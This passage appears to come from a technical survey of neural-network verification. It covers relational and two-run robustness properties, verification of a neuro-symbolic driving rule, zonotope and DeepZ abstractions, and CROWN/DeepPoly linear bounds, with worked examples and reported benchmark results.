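They illustrate the difference with a classifier whose two logits are x and 0. It predicts the first class when x is positive, and its confidence is at least 0.75 when x is at least ln 3 (about 1.1) or at most −ln 3. Two confident inputs with different classes are at least about 2.2 apart, so the symmetric property holds for ε = 1.5 and τ = 0.75. The asymmetric property fails because the classifier is confident at x = 1.1 but predicts a different class at x′ = −0.4, which is only 1.5 away.

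If both inputs range over [−2, 2] and the two runs are bounded separately, each run gets the exact interval [−2, 2] for its first logit. The analysis therefore allows a logit of 2 in one run and −2 in the other, which would give two predictions that disagree with about 88% confidence each. But the inputs would have to be 4 apart, and the limit is 1.5. The two boxes drop that limit before the first layer, so exact bounds in every later layer can't restore it. Athavale and colleagues give an example with two inputs in [0, 1] that may differ by at most 0.1. Describing them independently allows a difference anywhere in [−1, 1], which is ten times as wide as the true range of [−0.1, 0.1].

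A verifier can keep the limit by joining two copies of the network into one larger network and constraining their inputs. *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence* (Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues, 2024) does this, with an approximation of softmax that the solver Marabou can handle. According to the 2026 paper, the approach scaled to 15 ReLU neurons. Case splitting and zonotopes for pairs of runs are attempts to improve on this.

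Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, state the general problem for k runs of a network N:

for all x1, …, xk: if Φ(x1, …, xk), then Ψ(N(x1), …, N(xk))

Φ describes which inputs can occur together, and Ψ describes which outputs are acceptable together. The main example is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change δ that an attacker adds to many inputs. A faulty camera that distorts every image in the same way is a similar case. Suppose x1 and x2 each have a harmful perturbation, but no single perturbation harms both. A verifier that treats the runs separately cannot prove the second fact, because each run can fail on its own.

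A classifier that predicts by the sign of its input is enough to see why. Take x1 = 0.5, which should be positive, and x2 = −0.5, which should be negative, with δ anywhere in [−1, 1]. The margins by which the two predictions are correct are

m1 = 0.5 + δ

m2 = 0.5 − δ

The margins m1 and m2 both range over [−0.5, 1.5], so the box contains a point where both are negative. But m1 + m2 is always 1, so their average is always 0.5 and at least one margin is always 0.5 or more. Banerjee and Singh build their verifier, RACoon, on weighted averages of this kind. It computes a linear lower bound for each run's margin, combines the bounds with weights that add up to 1, and then finds the worst shared δ. Opposite effects of δ on different runs can cancel before the verifier takes absolute values, whereas bounding each run separately uses the worst δ for that run.

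### A driving rule over two networks

Linking properties also arise when a logical rule combines the outputs of several networks. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, consider two networks that receive the same dashcam image. One estimates the probability of a red light and the probability of a car in front, and the other assigns probabilities to accelerating and braking. The rule says that the vehicle must brake if there is a red light or a car in front, and that it must either accelerate or brake, but not both. It can therefore satisfy the rule by braking, or by accelerating when the road is clear. The probability that it does so is

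p = (1 − car)(1 − red)·accelerate + brake

An image passes if p exceeds 0.5 for every permitted perturbation. Suppose the networks' outputs have these ranges, which are illustrative and don't come from the paper:

- car and red in [0, 0.2];
- brake in [0.3, 0.9];
- accelerate in [0.1, 0.7].

The product (1 − car)(1 − red) then lies in [0.64, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives p a lower bound of 0.64 × 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.364 and an upper bound of 1 × 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6. The lower bound is too low to prove the property, and the upper bound is impossible for a probability. Each variable appears only once in the formula, so interval arithmetic adds no error, and [0.364, 1.6] is the exact range of p over the box. The lower bound comes from a point in the box where accelerate is 0.1 and brake is 0.3, although the two must add up to 1.

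Adding the constraint accelerate = 1 − brake fixes this, but only after some rearranging. Substituting 1 − brake for accelerate makes brake appear twice, and interval arithmetic returns [0.364, 1.6] again. Written with brake only once, the formula is

p = 1 − [1 − (1 − car)(1 − red)]·(1 − brake)

The bracket lies in [0, 0.36] and 1 − brake lies in [0.1, 0.7], so p lies in [0.748, 1], which proves the property.

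### Exact bounds through the logic, and what they gain

For larger sets of rules, even the exact range over the box is hard to compute. The probability that a logical formula holds is a polynomial that is linear in each variable when the others are fixed, so its minimum and maximum over a box lie at corners. With n network outputs, a solver may have to check all 2ⁿ corners in the worst case. Evaluating one corner from the original formula means adding up the probabilities of all the ways to satisfy it, which is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. Manginas and colleagues conclude from these two facts that exact propagation is NP^#P-hard. Their later published version, *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), proves that a yes-or-no version of the core computation is NP^PP-complete, where PP is a class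 of yes-or-no problems closely related to counting.

Compiling the formula once into a circuit of additions, subtractions and multiplications makes the value at each corner easy to compute, but searching over the corners is still NP-hard for every image. Manginas and colleagues therefore attach the circuit to the networks and run IBP through the whole system. In the first version of the paper, from February 2025, they compare this with a hybrid that uses IBP for the network and the optimisation solver Gurobi for the logic.

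The first test is addition. A network that recognises single handwritten digits with 98% accuracy receives several images, and the circuit computes the probability of each possible sum. The table shows the share of test cases that each method certifies at ε = 0.001.

| Number of digits | IBP throughout | IBP, then a solver for the logic |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.60% | 90.60% |
| 3 | 86.11% | 86.17% |
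| 4 | 81.21% | 81.33% |
| 5 | 76.67% | 78.31% |

The solver gains at most 1.64 percentage points, and it becomes impractical as the problem grows. The hybrid verified no test case within 72 hours at ε = 0.01 with five or six digits. Marabou, which is exact, averaged 314 seconds per image to verify the digit network alone.

However, both methods appear to start the logic from the same box, so this comparison does not test a box against a relational method. Manginas and colleagues describe a solver that confines each network output to its own interval, and they mention no constraint that a digit's ten probabilities add up to 1. A solver with that constraint might certify more than 78.31%. The source of the small gap is unclear. Interval arithmetic is exact over a box for a formula that only adds and multiplies non-negative numbers, so the gap probably comes from subtractions in the circuit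 or from a constraint that the description leaves out.

The second test applies the driving rule to 3,143 frames from real dashcam videos, with about a fifth held out for testing. The two networks have six layers each and are about 97% and 96% accurate.

| ε | Certified by IBP throughout |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the largest of these perturbations is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image. IBP also fails when its bounds are too loose, so the 0% does not show that such a small change can make the system break the rule. Manginas and colleagues omit the hybrid's results here because they are nearly identical. The circuit is small and the networks are large, so most of the error builds up inside the networks, which had only ordinary training. Restoring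 the link between accelerate and brake would help for some frames, as in the worked example, but not once all four intervals have grown to [0, 1], because p could then be 0 even with accelerate = 1 − brake.

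## Carrying linear relations forward with zonotopes

A *zonotope* can keep the relations that a box loses. If two neurons depend on the brightness of the same pixel, a zonotope records how strongly each one depends on it. When a later layer subtracts one neuron from the other, the shared part cancels.

### Affine arithmetic

Zonotopes come from *affine arithmetic*, an extension of interval arithmetic that represents each quantity as a centre plus a weighted sum of *noise symbols*, unknown numbers between −1 and 1. A quantity x in [2, 6] becomes 4 + 2·e1. Each symbol stands for one independent source of uncertainty, and its weight is the size of that source's effect on the quantity. Several quantities can share a symbol, so x − x becomes (4 + 2·e1) − (4 + 2·e1), which is exactly 0.

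In *A Zonotopic Framework for Functional Abstractions*, Goubault and Putot (2009) use affine arithmetic to analyse numerical programs. An early version of their method ran in FLUCTUAT, an industrial program analyser. In one example, a function f returns x + 1 if x is at least 0 and x − 1 otherwise. For x in [−1, 1], f(x) − x is always 1 or −1. Intervals bound f(x) by [−2, 2] and the difference by [−3, 3]. Affine arithmetic writes x as e1 and f(x) as e1 + e2, where e2 covers uncertainty about which branch the program takes. Subtracting x cancels e1 and leaves e2, which lies in [−1, 1].

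The same example shows that a smaller shape can give a worse bound. The pairs (x, f(x)) form two line segments, and Goubault and Putot find a zonotope around them that lies strictly inside the zonotope above. But they describe it with new symbols unrelated to e1, so subtracting the input gives [−3, 3], as it does with plain intervals. Precision depends on using the same symbol for the same cause throughout.

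Albarghouthi credits a 2005 paper by Girard with introducing the zonotope domain to check systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching. Gehr and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2018 with AI2.

### Affine layers without loss

A zonotope is the set of all points

c + G·e, with every entry of e in [−1, 1]

The vector c holds the centre of each neuron's range. The matrix G has a row for each neuron and a column for each noise symbol. An input box is a zonotope in which every coordinate has its own symbol, so G has the radii on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If two coordinates have the same row, as in (2 + e1, 2 + e1), the zonotope is a diagonal line segment. Adding another symbol to the second coordinate, as in (2 + e1, 2 + e1 + e2), sweeps that segment up and down to make a parallelogram. Each symbol sweeps the shape equally far in opposite directions, so a zonotope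 is symmetric about c and its faces come in parallel pairs.

A neuron's bounds are its centre plus or minus the sum of the absolute values in its row of G, because each symbol can independently take its worst value.

An affine layer turns one zonotope into another:

W(c + G·e) + b = (Wc + b) + (WG)·e

This is an equality, so the new zonotope contains exactly the points that the layer produces from the old one and preserves all the relations between coordinates. After two affine layers, an input box with radius r has the true output radius, |W2W1| r. IBP takes absolute values at each layer, while the zonotope method takes them only when computing a bound. Stacking affine layers therefore loses no precision, and eight 45-degree rotations return the square to its original size.

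The extra precision requires more computation. The layer multiplies W by every column of G, so a zonotope with 784 symbols, one for each pixel in a small image of a handwritten digit, needs 784 matrix-vector products where IBP needs two.

Properties that link outputs also become easier to check. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, describe a verifier that can use several abstract domains together. In one of their examples, the goal is to prove y0 ≤ y1 for the outputs

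y0 = −2 + 3·e0 + 2·e1

y1 = e0 + 2·e1

The separate intervals of y0 and y1 are [−7, 3] and [−3, 3], which overlap. Their difference, y0 − y1, is −2 + 2·e0, which lies in [−4, 0], so the property holds. PyRAT computes this difference by adding a layer to the end of the network. With a zonotope, unlike with a box, this step also works when the outputs are related through separate hidden neurons, because two neurons that both equal 5 + 5·e1 cancel exactly.

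### The DeepZ rule for an unstable ReLU

A stable ReLU is also easy to handle. If its input is never negative, the output has the same centre and weights as the input. If its input is never positive, the output is 0. An unstable ReLU is harder because its input can fall on either side of the bend at zero, which a zonotope can't represent exactly.

AI2 handled this case with a join, an operation that encloses two zonotopes in a single one. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) describes that rule as slow and imprecise. Its verifier, DeepZ, instead uses a formula that handles each neuron separately.

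The formula approximates ReLU(x) by a line λx and treats the rest as error. Suppose x lies in [l, u], with l negative and u positive, and λ is between 0 and 1. The error, ReLU(x) − λx, takes these values:

- −λl at x = l;
- 0 at x = 0;
- (1 − λ)u at x = u.

Between these points it changes linearly, so it ranges from 0 to the larger of −λl and (1 − λ)u. A steeper line raises the first of these and lowers the second, so the largest error is as small as possible when the two are equal. That happens at

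λ = u / (u − l)

where the largest error is −ul/(u − l). Half of this is μ = −ul / (2(u − l)). The error lies in [0, 2μ], which is the same as μ + μ·e_new for a new noise symbol e_new. The output is therefore

y = λx + μ + μ·e_new

Since x is already a weighted sum of noise symbols, y depends on the same symbols, with each weight multiplied by λ, and includes a new symbol only for the error.

On a graph of output against input, the rule encloses the bent line in a parallelogram. Singh and colleagues prove that no zonotope rule that changes only y can use a parallelogram with a smaller area. They reject minimising the volume of the whole zonotope, another sensible goal, because it would take too much computation, partly because neurons could no longer be handled one at a time.

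With λ = 0, the parallelogram becomes the IBP rectangle. For x in [−1, 1], the rectangle has area 2 and the DeepZ parallelogram has area 1. But the parallelogram doesn't lie inside the rectangle, because it extends down to y = −0.5 and the rectangle stops at y = 0, the lowest value a ReLU can return. Albarghouthi therefore calls the two approximations incomparable.

For the sigmoid and tanh functions, DeepZ uses the smallest-area parallelogram whose lowest and highest outputs match the function's true range. A DeepZ bound on a single sigmoid is therefore no wider than the interval bound for the same input range. The same requirement would be useless for an unstable ReLU, because only λ = 0 satisfies it.

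### The two-neuron network again

In the example network from the first section, the inputs x1 and x2 lie in [−1, 1], so they are themselves noise symbols. The two ReLUs receive x1 + x2 and x1 − x2, which both range over [−2, 2]. The DeepZ rule gives λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.5 for each:

h1 = 0.5(x1 + x2) + 0.5 + 0.5·e3

h2 = 0.5(x1 − x2) + 0.5 + 0.5·e4

Adding them cancels x2:

s = x1 + 1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4

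The bounds on s are therefore [−1, 3].

| Method | Bounds on s | Proves s < 3.5 | Proves s < 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | [0, 4] | no | no |
| DeepZ | [−1, 3] | yes | no |
| Both, intersected | [0, 3] | yes | no |
| True range | [0, 2] | yes | yes |

DeepZ removes half of the slack above the true maximum, but it adds slack below the true minimum, where IBP had none. The two intervals have the same width, so which method is better depends on the property being verified.

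The remaining slack comes from e3 and e4. DeepZ keeps the relations that come from the inputs, but it treats the errors it introduces as independent, even though both depend on x1 and x2. Solving the equations above for the errors gives e3 = |x1 + x2| − 1 and e4 = |x1 − x2| − 1. The two absolute values add up to twice the larger of |x1| and |x2|, which is at most 2, so e3 + e4 is never positive. If DeepZ used this fact, s would be at most x1 + 1, and the upper bound would be exactly 2.

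Running both domains and intersecting their intervals gives [0, 3]. PyRAT runs the box domain by default because it takes little computation and is exact for a ReLU on a given interval. The intersection can also help in later layers. If the next layer applied a ReLU to s, DeepZ alone would use the range [−1, 3], treat the neuron as unstable and add another error. The box bound shows that s is never negative, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged.

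### The growing number of noise symbols

Every unstable ReLU adds a column to G that all later layers carry. Lemesle and colleagues put the complexity of each operation at no less than the number of neurons in the layer times the number of symbols. If the input is a 784-pixel digit image and earlier layers contain 1,000 unstable ReLUs, a zonotope stores 1,785 numbers per neuron, including the centre, while a box stores two. A sigmoid adds a new symbol unless its input range is a single number.

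The cost therefore depends on the perturbation as well as the network. Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on a convolutional network with 34,688 hidden units, trained for certification with the method of Mirman and colleagues. For the first 100 images in the MNIST test set of handwritten digits, DeepZ gave these results:

| ε | Verified | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
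| 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |

A larger ε makes more ReLUs unstable, which adds symbols and error, so the analysis becomes slower and less precise. On a network with 88,500 hidden units and the same kind of training, DeepZ again verified 97% at ε = 0.1, in an average of 133 seconds. These percentages depend heavily on training, so they don't show what zonotopes achieve on ordinary networks.

On a smaller network with 610 hidden units, Singh and colleagues found AI2 significantly less precise and slower than DeepZ. Both use zonotopes, so the rule for the ReLU matters as well as the shape. DeepZ matched the precision of Fast-Lin, a verifier based on linear bounds, and ran up to 2.5 times faster. Unlike Fast-Lin, DeepZ accounts for rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic by storing each weight as a small interval.

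Rewriting part of a network can avoid some symbols. Many image classifiers contain layers that take the larger of two numbers, and an earlier tool replaced this operation with ReLUs:

max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b)

The maximum of a and b can be written as ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b), where the last two terms always add up to b. But for b in [−1, 1], DeepZ approximates each ReLU separately and turns those two terms into b + 0.25·e5 − 0.25·e6, which has two new symbols and a range of [−1.5, 1.5]. PyRAT computes ReLU(a − b) + b instead, which adds at most one new symbol and no error for b.

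Where rewriting isn't enough, a verifier can merge symbols, a step known as *order reduction*. One way is to take a group of symbols and give each neuron a single new symbol in their place, weighted by the sum of the absolute values of the old weights. The new zonotope contains the old one, so the analysis stays sound, but the neurons no longer share the causes in that group. Merging all four symbols in the example network gives

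h1 = 0.5 + 1.5·e5

h2 = 0.5 + 1.5·e6

and s then ranges over [−2, 4]. Halving the number of symbols has brought back IBP's upper bound of 4, because x2 no longer cancels, and the lower bound is worse than either method gave before.

It is usually better to merge symbols with small weights and keep the important ones. PyRAT lets the user set a maximum number of symbols and uses heuristics to choose which to merge. Merging all symbols after each layer leaves a box, so order reduction gives a range of methods between zonotopes and intervals.

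### Constraints on the noise symbols

The symbols of an ordinary zonotope vary independently over a box. A *constrained zonotope* adds linear constraints that rule out some combinations of their values. *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection* (Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot, 2010) introduced constraints of this kind to analyse programs that test a condition. Its main example is a program that starts with x in [0, 10] and computes y = x² − x. If y is at least 0, it sets y to x/10, and otherwise to x² + 2.

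The final value of y lies in [0, 3], because the second branch runs only when x is between 0 and 1. Intervals, polyhedra and ordinary zonotopes all give a range at least as wide as [0, 102]. They don't use the test on y to narrow x, so they allow x = 10 in the second branch, where x² + 2 is 102.

Ghorbal and colleagues write x as 5 + 5·e1, which makes y equal to 32.5 + 45·e1 + 12.5·e2 before the test. In the second branch this expression is negative. Since e2 is at least −1, e1 must be below −0.444, so x is below about 2.78. The final upper bound falls from 102 to 9.72, which is still more than three times the true maximum because e2 comes from approximating x² but the analysis treats it as independent of e1.

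PyRAT applies the idea to neural networks. For each unstable ReLU, it keeps the DeepZ formula and adds the constraints y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, which cut the parallelogram down to a triangle. Finding a bound now means solving an optimisation problem, because the symbols can no longer all take their worst values separately. General-purpose solvers struggle as the number of constraints grows, so Lemesle and colleagues use a shortcut. Subtracting a non-negative quantity from s can only lower it, so for any multipliers m1 and m2 that are at least 0,

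s ≥ s − m1·h1 − m2·h2

and any lower bound on the right-hand side is also a lower bound on s. With both multipliers at 0, the bound is −1, as before. With both at 0.5, the right-hand side is half of s and the bound is −0.5. With both at 1, it is exactly 0. PyRAT improves the multipliers step by step with gradient ascent, and it can stop at any point because every choice gives a sound bound.

The constraints recover the true lower bound of the example network, but the upper bound stays at 3. At x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, both ReLUs receive 1, but the constraints still allow h1 = h2 = 1.5. The constraint that would fix this, e3 + e4 ≤ 0, involves two neurons, while PyRAT's constraints treat each ReLU separately.

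*Hybrid zonotopes* remove the error altogether. They add equality constraints and binary symbols, which can only be −1 or 1. Each setting of the binary symbols gives one constrained zonotope, and the hybrid zonotope is the union of these. It doesn't have to be convex, so it can represent both straight pieces of a ReLU exactly. It can also represent the two line segments formed by ReLU(t) and ReLU(−t), which no convex shape can represent exactly. For the example network, it would give the true range of [0, 2].

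The description stays fairly small, since a layer of d ReLUs adds 4d ordinary symbols, d binary symbols and 3d constraints. But d binary symbols have 2^d settings, and extracting a bound means solving a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. According to Lemesle and colleagues, this restricts hybrid zonotopes to small networks for now. Polynomial zonotopes, another extension, multiply noise symbols together to describe curved sets.

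### Tracking the difference between two runs

An ordinary zonotope can relate the neurons of two runs if both runs use the same input symbols. But each unstable ReLU adds a separate error to each run, and those errors don't cancel. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), by Teuber, Kern and colleagues, therefore carries three zonotopes through the layers, one for each run and a third, the *differential zonotope*, for the difference between them.

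Suppose the first network computes W1·x + b1 in some layer and the second computes W2·y + b2. If Δ is the difference x − y before the layer, the difference after it is

W1·Δ + (W1 − W2)·y + (b1 − b2)

When the two networks are identical, this is W1·Δ. For a ReLU, the difference ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) lies between 0 and x − y, so two equal inputs give a difference of exactly 0 even if the bounds on x and y are loose. The differential zonotope therefore gave [0, 0] for two copies of the same network in the example of Athavale and colleagues. They obtain [−1, 1] from separate zonotopes, using a weight of 0.5 for the unstable neuron's error where the DeepZ rule gives 0.25. With the DeepZ weight, the bound is [−0.5, 0.5], which still doesn't prove that the copies agree.

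Whether the third zonotope helps depends on the property being proved. In the experiments of *Revisiting Differential Verification*, it helped to prove that two networks' outputs differ by at most a fixed amount, and it allowed proofs over larger input regions. It slowed down proofs that two networks always predict the same class, plausibly because a small difference between outputs can still change the prediction where two classes are almost tied. Differential zonotopes helped on two families of benchmarks when the proof required agreement only on confident predictions, which excludes near-ties.

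Athavale and colleagues extended the method in June 2026 to global robustness, where one network receives two different inputs. They first had to find a way to describe the inputs. Suppose x and y both lie in [0, 1] and differ by at most 0.1. The obvious descriptions fail:

- Using 0.5 + 0.5·e1 for both inputs makes them equal, so the analysis would be unsound.
- Giving each input its own symbol loses the limit on their difference, as separate boxes do.
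- Giving the difference its own symbol as well, 0.1·e3, keeps it small but disconnects it from x and y, which makes later bounds looser.
- Setting y to x + 0.1·e2 allows y to leave the permitted region, with values from −0.1 to 1.1.

Their solution, the *differential halo zonotope*, splits the perturbation evenly between the inputs:

x = 0.5 + 0.45·e1 + 0.05·e2

y = 0.5 + 0.45·e1 + 0.05·e3

x − y = 0.05·e2 − 0.05·e3

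Both inputs now cover [0, 1], and their difference covers [−0.1, 0.1]. Athavale and colleagues prove, with the proof assistant Isabelle, that this encoding describes exactly the permitted pairs. The shared symbol e1 moves both inputs together, and each of the other two symbols moves one input within a small range around the shared position.

After the last layer, the tool TwoSafe uses a linear program for each pair of different classes to look for values of the noise symbols at which one run confidently predicts the first class and the other run confidently predicts the second. A prediction counts as confident if the leading logit exceeds every other by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is about 2.2 for a threshold τ of 0.9. If no such values exist for any pair of classes, the network is robust.

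If the check is inconclusive, TwoSafe halves the range of a noise symbol and checks each part. Splitting e1 gives the input ranges [0, 0.55] and [0.45, 1], and the overlap ensures that every permitted pair lies in at least one part. Cutting the input interval at 0.5 and checking each half separately would be unsound, since it would miss the pair x = 0.49 and y = 0.51.

The experiments used networks from four applications, with a two-hour limit per proof. The table shows selected results for three of them: an 80-ReLU network that classifies particles at CERN (LHC), a 300-ReLU network for aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), and a 500-ReLU network that recognises human activity from 561 sensor measurements (HAR). The asymmetric property requires a confident output for one of the two inputs, and the symmetric property requires one for both.

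| Network | ε | τ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.8 | timeout | proved, 58 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.9 | proved, 0.7 s | proved, 38 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.6 | timeout | proved, 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved, 182 s | proved, 146 s |
| HAR | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved, 1.4 s | proved, 11 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | counterexample, 11 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.9 | timeout | proved, 11 s |

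The earlier solver-based method proved none of these cases. It timed out, ran out of memory or reported false counterexamples. On the fourth network, which has only seven hidden neurons, both tools finished in about two seconds.

Several things besides the differential zonotope contribute to this gap. The older tool's softmax approximation has an error of up to 0.40 with five classes, which explains its false counterexamples. The HAR network was also trained to favour small weights, which has made other networks easier to verify. Athavale and colleagues verified every successful HAR case without case splitting, which suggests that the bounds themselves were tight there. The ACAS Xu proofs of the symmetric property relied heavily on case splitting, with between 2,838 and 168,798 splits.

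The ACAS Xu guarantees may also hold trivially, because a network that never reaches the confidence threshold satisfies both properties. TwoSafe found inputs that reach the threshold for the other three networks but none for ACAS Xu. It checked only the centres of the zonotopes, so such inputs may still exist.

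## Bounding each neuron by linear functions of the input

A zonotope describes each neuron with one linear formula and stores the approximation errors in extra noise symbols. Another family of methods uses no extra symbols and gives each neuron two linear functions, a lower and an upper bound on its value. These methods substitute the input ranges only after writing both bounds in terms of the network's inputs alone.

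### Symbolic intervals

As long as every ReLU is stable, a single formula is enough. Li, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation*, give the example

o = ReLU(2x + 3y) − ReLU(x − y)

with x in [4, 6] and y in [3, 4]. IBP bounds the two ReLUs by [17, 24] and [0, 3], so it bounds o by [14, 24]. But neither ReLU ever receives a negative input, so a verifier can replace both with their inputs. The output is then x + 4y, which gives the exact range, [16, 22].

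This stops working at an unstable ReLU, whose output isn't a single linear function. ReluVal, a verifier from 2018, discards the formula there and continues with the interval [0, u], where u is the ReLU's largest possible input. Both ReLUs in the two-neuron example from the first section are unstable, so ReluVal bounds s by [0, 4], as IBP does.

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*, replaced this reset with a pair of parallel lines. For an input z in [l, u], their verifier Neurify uses

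λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ λ(z − l), with λ = u/(u − l)

These lines enclose the same parallelogram as the DeepZ rule. For z in [−1, 1], the largest possible error falls from 1 to 0.5, and the output keeps some of its dependence on the inputs. Wang and colleagues report that the lines remove 59.64% more overestimation error on average than ReluVal's symbolic intervals. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out that the new range isn't contained in the old one, so the lines don't improve every bound.

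### Choosing the lower line

The smallest convex set around the graph of an unstable ReLU is a triangle with three sides:

- ReLU(z) ≥ 0
- ReLU(z) ≥ z
- ReLU(z) ≤ λ(z − l)

The triangle's upper side is a single line, so there is little reason to use any other upper bound. Its lower boundary has two sides, so a choice is needed when a method allows only one lower line per neuron. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is sound.

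*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which lets the upper and lower lines have different slopes. For ReLUs, it sets the lower slope α to 0 if −l is at least u and to 1 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lines. For z in [−1, 3], this area is 6 with a lower slope of 0, 3 with Neurify's parallel lines, and 2 with a lower slope of 1. The full triangle has an area of 1.5. In the paper's experiments, CROWN certified radii up to 26% larger than Fast-Lin did, which requires parallel lines.

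CROWN also handles smooth activations such as the sigmoid. Where the curve bends downwards, a tangent bounds it from above and a straight line between the curve's endpoints bounds it from below. Where it bends upwards, the tangent gives the lower bound and the line between the endpoints gives the upper bound.

Researchers developed several of these rules independently and under different names. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) groups them by how they bound an unstable ReLU. The table follows that grouping and adds α-CROWN, a later method that adjusts the slope.

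| Methods | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal, hBox | 0 | u |
| DeepZ, Fast-Lin, Neurify, CAP | λz | λ(z − l) |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | 0 or z | λ(z − l) |
| α-CROWN | αz, with α adjusted | λ(z − l) |

DeepPoly appeared in 2019 as an abstract domain, while CROWN came from work on adversarial examples, but they use the same bounds for ReLUs. A method's name does not always show which bounds it uses. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of CROWN with parallel lines, which by this grouping is Fast-Lin. The method is meant to let the owner of a network and the owner of an image compute a bound together without showing each other their data. Parallel lines suit this purpose because they have equal slopes, so one matrix of coefficients serves both bounds.

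### Back-substitution

To bound a neuron, CROWN and DeepPoly start from its formula in terms of the previous layer and work backwards. They compute an upper bound as follows.

1. Write the neuron as a weighted sum of the ReLUs in the previous layer.
2. Replace each ReLU with one of its lines. If its coefficient is positive, use the upper line. If its coefficient is negative, use the lower line.
3. Replace each ReLU's input with its own formula in terms of the layer before, and collect the terms.
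4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.
5. Put in numbers.

For a lower bound, the two lines in step 2 swap places. Step 5 is called *concretization*. If the remaining formula is a·x + b and each input lies within ε of x0, the largest value is

a·x0 + b + ε Σ_j |a_j|

As with zonotopes, the verifier takes absolute values only after it has added the contributions of all the paths from an input to the neuron.

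The sign rule in step 2 is necessary for soundness. Take the network of Li and colleagues again, but with y in [4.5, 5], so that x − y lies in [−1, 1.5] and the second ReLU is unstable. This ReLU has coefficient −1 in the output, so an upper bound on o needs a lower bound on the ReLU. Since 1.5 is greater than 1, CROWN chooses a lower slope of 1:

o ≤ 2x + 3y − (x − y) = x + 4y ≤ 26

The lower bound on o uses the ReLU's upper line, which is 0.6(x − y + 1):

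o ≥ 2x + 3y − 0.6(x − y + 1) = 1.4x + 3.6y − 0.6 ≥ 21.2

The true range of o is [21.5, 26], and IBP gives [20, 27]. Using the ReLU's upper line for both bounds would give an upper bound of 25.8, which is unsound because o reaches 26 at x = 6 and y = 5.

Choosing the lines for a ReLU requires numerical bounds l and u on its input, so the verifier goes through the network from front to back and runs a full back-substitution at every layer to compute them. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) describes DeepPoly as storing two linear bounds and an interval for each neuron. The final back-substitution starts from the difference between two logits, so it includes the merging step described earlier for order properties.

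### The two-neuron network again

Zelazny, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimizing Back-Substitution Methods for Neural Network Verification*, use an example that contains the two-neuron network from the first section. Both ReLUs receive inputs in [−2, 2], so λ is 0.5 and the upper lines are

h1 ≤ 0.5(x1 + x2) + 1

h2 ≤ 0.5(x1 − x2) + 1

Adding them gives

s ≤ (0.5 + 0.5)·x1 + (0.5 − 0.5)·x2 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

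The x2 terms cancel in the second bracket. IBP has already replaced h1 and h2 with the number 2, so it has no x2 terms to cancel and gets 4.

For the lower bound, −l equals u, so CROWN sets the slopes to 0 and gets s ≥ 0. The result is [0, 3], the same interval the previous section obtained by intersecting the intervals from IBP and DeepZ. Neurify's parallel lines give [−1, 3], as DeepZ does.

The full example of Zelazny and colleagues has another layer, in which terms cancel among hidden neurons as well. It adds an input x3, also in [−1, 1], and a neuron h3 = ReLU(x3). The output is

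ReLU(h1 + h2) + ReLU(−h1 + h2 + h3) + ReLU(−h1 + h2 − h3)

The first of these ReLUs is always on, and the upper lines of the other two have slopes 0.6 and 0.4. Substituting them gives h1 a total coefficient of 1 − 0.6 − 0.4 = 0, so h1 drops out, leaving 2·h2 + 0.2·h3 + 2.4. One more substitution gives

x1 − x2 + 0.1·x3 + 4.5 ≤ 6.6

IBP gives an upper bound of 9 for the same output, and the true maximum is 6.

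Going further back can help, which Zelazny and colleagues explain as a trade-off. Each substitution replaces an exact value with a bound and so can only make the formula looser, but the verifier finally evaluates the formula over a set that it knows more exactly. The inputs actually form a box, while the hidden neurons do not. Sometimes stopping early is better. With parallel lines, going back to the inputs gives s ≥ −1, but stopping at the hidden layer gives s ≥ 0, because h1 and h2 are never negative.

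### Forward and backward

A zonotope has to enclose an unstable ReLU in a parallelogram, because one formula with a symmetric error describes both the upper and lower bounds. CROWN uses a separate formula for each bound, so it can use triangular regions with smaller area.

In exchange, two linear bounds record less about the errors. Let h = ReLU(z) with z in [−1, 1], and suppose two later neurons, p and q, both equal h. Carrying the bounds on h forward gives both neurons the lower bound 0.5z and the upper bound 0.5z + 0.5. The difference p − q is always 0, but these bounds only show that it lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. A zonotope gives 0 because p and q share the noise symbol for the error in h. Back-substitution also gives 0 because p − q becomes h − h before the verifier replaces h with a line.

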